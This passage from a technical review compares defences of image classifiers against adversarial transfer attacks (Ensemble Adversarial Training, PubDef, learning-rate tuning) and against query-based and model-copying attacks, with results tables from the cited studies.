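- a file with the result for every image, source and target

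## Resistance to transfer attacks as a goal in itself

A developer who keeps a model's weights on a private server may care more about the off-diagonal cells than the diagonal. An outsider can't compute the white-box attack without the weights, but can download a similar model and use it to craft a transfer attack. Some defences are therefore designed only for high accuracy under transfer attack and accept a poor white-box result. Whether this makes sense depends on how secret the weights stay and on what an attacker can do without them.

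### The dispute over black-box security

Tramèr and colleagues consider white-box security the stronger property and would ideally want it, but they call black-box security "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for deployed models. There is good evidence that it is more tractable, since after years of work on adversarial training, even the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard loses about 20 points of accuracy under white-box attack.

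Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender can't reasonably expect to keep the defence algorithm secret, even from a black-box attacker. They add that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, "but not the other way around".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Carlini and colleagues allow some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys, and a defender may do the same if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector that it adds to every output fails the second, since an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

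A developer who publishes the training method but hides the weights is using the weights as a secret key, and they make a poor one. Replacing leaked weights means training again, which took 50 machines for the ImageNet models of Tramèr and colleagues. The new network would be trained the same way as the leaked one, so the attacker would still have a closely matched source model. Even an attacker who can't read the weights can train a copy on the model's outputs.

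Hiding other details does not reliably protect a model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that attacks transfer best on average when the source and target models are both defended or both undefended, but an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended can try both kinds of source. For most images in the deepfake study, at least one source model fooled the detector, even when no source shared the detector's architecture or full training data.

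Hiding which defence is in use may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks through one public purifier and tested them on others, including simple filters, image compression and diffusion models. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded on 80.4% of images on average, without any queries. However, the source and target used the same classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker knew much more than one would if all the weights were secret.

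White-box robustness does imply black-box robustness, but it guarantees only a minimum accuracy. A model with 50% robust accuracy keeps at least 50% under every transfer attack within the budget. Another model could have 0% robust accuracy and still keep 80% under every transfer attack tried so far. If those attacks were the only real threat, the second model would be the better choice.

### Ensemble Adversarial Training

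Tramèr and colleagues designed Ensemble Adversarial Training to fix the failure of one-step adversarial training, in which a network learns to weaken the attack on itself. In each batch, the developer replaces half the images with Step-LL examples, computed either on the network in training or on one of several other networks with fixed weights, chosen at random. The network can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks, so it has to learn to classify them.

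They tested the result against transfer attacks from three source models not used in training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. They ran five attacks on each source and five on all three together, for a total of 20. The table below gives accuracies in per cent on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. Its last column is the lowest accuracy under any of the 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Lowest transfer result |
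|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
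| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training reduced the worst transfer error from 34.5% to 27.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks that take several steps or begin with a random one. Under those attacks, their error rates were similar to those of the one-step-trained Inception v3, which kept only 35.2% accuracy when the attack began with a random step. The method raised accuracy in the off-diagonal cells of the target's column, but the target's true white-box accuracy remained poor.

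Adding a third fixed network improved Inception v3's result by only 0.6 points under transfer attack and worsened it by 13.3 points under white-box Step-LL. With more fixed networks in rotation, Inception v3 generated fewer of its own training examples. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the weights being trained, and that the variety of sources mattered less.

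They also derived an upper limit on the network's error under transfer attacks it has not seen. The limit applies if the network does well against the fixed networks' examples and the new attack is not much stronger on average than the ones in training. The second condition appeared to hold in their tests. The strongest transfer attack was one-step FGSM, and attacking all three held-out networks together did no better than attacking them one at a time.

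Later attacks were much stronger. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 images to test an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble training, at almost the same budget. A momentum attack on the averaged outputs of four undefended networks fooled it on 69.1% of images, and the same attack on twenty networks fooled it on 95.2%. The corresponding figure from the original test is about 8.5%, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

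A single source model may be enough for an attacker. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* reports that the FRO attack, using only an Inception v3 as its source, fooled three ensemble-trained networks on 89.7% to 96.2% of images. Tramèr and colleagues had used an Inception v3 as a fixed network when training every ensemble-trained model in the table, so the defence probably failed even against a kind of source used in its training.

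### PubDef

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the goal further. Its attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it. The attacker does not have the target's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a model, and can submit some adversarial images but not run a query attack. The operator keeps the weights secret to prevent white-box attacks and uses monitoring and randomness to stop repeated queries, which leaves PubDef to defend against transfer attacks from public models.

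The attacker's options then form a finite list of source models and attack algorithms. PubDef trains one network to minimise

E [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ′, y) ]

where xᵢ′ is the image altered by the i-th combination of source and attack, and πᵢ is the weight that the developer gives to that combination. None of the altered images depends on the current weights θ, so the developer can compute them all in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 rounds of training take about half as long as with adversarial training.

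The first, simpler scheme used four networks, each trained against a different source, and a defender who picked one at random. With the best possible choice of probabilities, this gave 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained on all four sources had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each.

To choose the sources, they sorted public models by training method: normal, adversarial in the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial in the ℓ2 norm, or designed to resist ordinary image corruption such as noise. They trained PubDef on PGD examples from one model of each kind, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which had no suitable ℓ2 models and so used three sources. They then tested it against 264 combinations of 11 attacks and 24 public models. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any single combination, in per cent.

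| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, transfer | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same architecture | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Under transfer attacks, PubDef is 19.8 points more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (where it reaches 88.6%) and 26.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%, so it resists only particular attacks.

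How much this matters depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose a fraction λ of attackers on CIFAR-10 have the weights and the rest transfer from public models. PubDef's accuracy under attack is then 88.6(1 − λ) per cent. An attacker with the adversarially trained network's weights can also use the transfer attacks, so that network's accuracy is at most 68.8% against anyone who picks the best attack. PubDef is therefore ahead whenever λ is below about 22%. But λ will rise if the weights leak, because every attacker who obtains them will use them.

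The test probably makes PubDef look stronger than it is. It reports the lowest accuracy in any single cell, but the threat model allows several attempts. Accuracy under the worst attack for each image would suit that threat model better and could not be higher. The choice of training sources also drew on the test models, because Sitawarin and colleagues checked a first version against attacks from every public model and then replaced one source on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. This is fair if the defender knows all the public models, but it makes the result weaker evidence about models released later. On CIFAR-10, where they replaced no sources, accuracy on combinations outside the training set was at most 1.7 points lower than on those inside it.

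The choice of sources matters a great deal, though. Picking one at random from each group gave an average accuracy of 77.3% on CIFAR-10, but leaving out the corruption-resistant source reduced it to 56.9%, below that of adversarial training. Whenever a group was left out, the most damaging attack came from that group. Attacks from a new public model trained in a fifth way could therefore do much more harm than those from the 24 models in the test.

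The attacks were also fairly simple. Sitawarin and colleagues tried combining four public models, one from each group, but this attack was weaker than the best single source, leaving accuracy at 91.7% rather than 88.6%. They left more sophisticated combinations to future work. This is an important gap because attacks using twenty sources were effective against Ensemble Adversarial Training, although PubDef trains on a wider range of sources.

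The assumption that the attacker can't train a model is the weakest, and Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could do so. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests this case on a defence for speech recognition systems built by fine-tuning a public model. Under attacks from the public base model, the defence had an average word error rate of 27.8, compared with 42.8 for a baseline called Standard-AFT (lower is better for the defender). When the attacker trained a source model on public recordings using the defence's own procedure, the rates were 43.1 and 45.0. Knowing the procedure let the attacker remove most of the defence's advantage without the weights or the private training data, as one would expect from Carlini and colleagues' rule.

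Developers still pursue the narrower goal of resisting transfer attacks. *MAPE* (2026) presents a defence that can be added to different classifiers without being retrained, and reports better results against these attacks than the high-level guided denoiser.

### Training settings that help against one attacker and hurt against another

A developer can increase resistance to transfer attacks by changing ordinary training settings, without using adversarial examples. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the learning rate, the size of the step taken at each weight update. They tested each network at 8/255 with a transfer attack computed on ten other networks, and with 500 queries of Square Attack. The table shows results for single networks, in per cent. By the study's definition, the last two columns count images whose predicted label the attack did not change,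 whether or not that label was correct.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 65 | 14 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |

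Lower learning rates made models more resistant to transfer attacks but less resistant to query attacks. On CIFAR-10, this trade-off might be worthwhile for a developer concerned only about transfer attacks. On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 gained 9 points under transfer attack but lost 22 points of clean accuracy, which few developers would accept.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the pattern to smoothness, meaning how slowly a network's gradient changes as the image changes. Training with large steps tends to produce smoother networks. A query attack has to change the image more to fool a smooth network, but the network's gradients also align better with those of other smooth networks, including the attacker's source models. The mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements, because in the formula for the upper limit on transfer, making the target less smooth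 raises the limit if nothing else changes. The explanation therefore depends on the gradients also becoming less aligned, which Zimmer and Karame do report.

Other settings had smaller or less regular effects. Larger batches and lower weight decay, which penalises large weights less, improved resistance to transfer attacks. Momentum made almost no difference unless the developer combined several networks trained on separate parts of the data. For ensembles trained on the full dataset, momentum and batch size hardly changed resistance to query-based attacks.

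Resistance to transfer attacks and resistance to query attacks can sometimes improve together. In a search over 100 combinations of settings for a single CIFAR-10 network, one combination scored 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack, both better than the default settings, with 87% clean accuracy. Adversarial training scored much higher, at about 69% and 68%, with similar clean accuracy, but it needed much more computation.

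All ten source networks were trained with the default settings, so the attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train the sources the same way. If mismatched smoothness protects the target, matching the smoothness should remove some of the protection.

### Queries and copies of the target

Even if the weights stay secret, a source–target grid covers only attackers who never use the target's outputs. Awad and colleagues, for instance, specify "zero queries to the target". Kurakin and colleagues describe two further options for attackers when the public can query the target. Attackers can use its outputs to guide a direct search for an adversarial example, or to train a source model to imitate it.

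PubDef and adversarial training differ clearly when an attack searches for adversarial examples on the target itself. This table gives accuracies in per cent under Square Attack, which uses the target's confidence scores.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 100 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 100 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 0.2 | 49.9 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial training | 77.9 | 67.3 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
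| PubDef | 55.2 | 8.8 | 55.1 | 32.3 |

PubDef loses nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can make 1,000 queries per image, while adversarial training loses only about 11 points more than it does with 100 queries. Djilani and colleagues likewise found that ImageNet models built to withstand white-box attacks resisted query and transfer attacks well.

An operator can make queries less useful by returning only the label. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a label-only attack with 1,000 queries and measured the largest pixel change it needed, averaged over images. On CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 0.031, this was 0.028 for the undefended network, 0.047 for PubDef and 0.154 for adversarial training. On ImageNet, the attack needed changes of about 0.18 to 0.20 on all three networks, more than ten times the usual budget of 4/255. Hiding the scores and limiting the number of queries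 therefore gives real protection on ImageNet, though some images may still be easy to attack despite the high average.

Adding random noise to each input also helped. With enough noise, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 1,000 queries, compared with 78.9% for adversarial training with the same noise, and its clean accuracy was about 4 points higher. An attacker could repeat each query and average the answers to cancel some of the noise, so the result depends on the operator limiting queries.

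Copying the target, as Papernot and colleagues did with commercial classifiers, is harder to represent in a grid because each target needs its own copy, so no single source model can supply the whole row. An evaluator can still add a row for this attack by training one copy per target, with the same number of queries and the same training procedure for each. Kurakin and colleagues point out that copying deliberately pushes the two models towards high transfer. It also gets around gradient masking, because the copy can have usable gradients even if the target does not.

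Attackers can also combine the methods, starting from several source models and using a few queries to refine the result. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for these combined attacks, argues that earlier tests overstated the attacks' strength because they neglected robust targets, overlooked how the choice of source models affects the results, and did not check whether the queries were needed.
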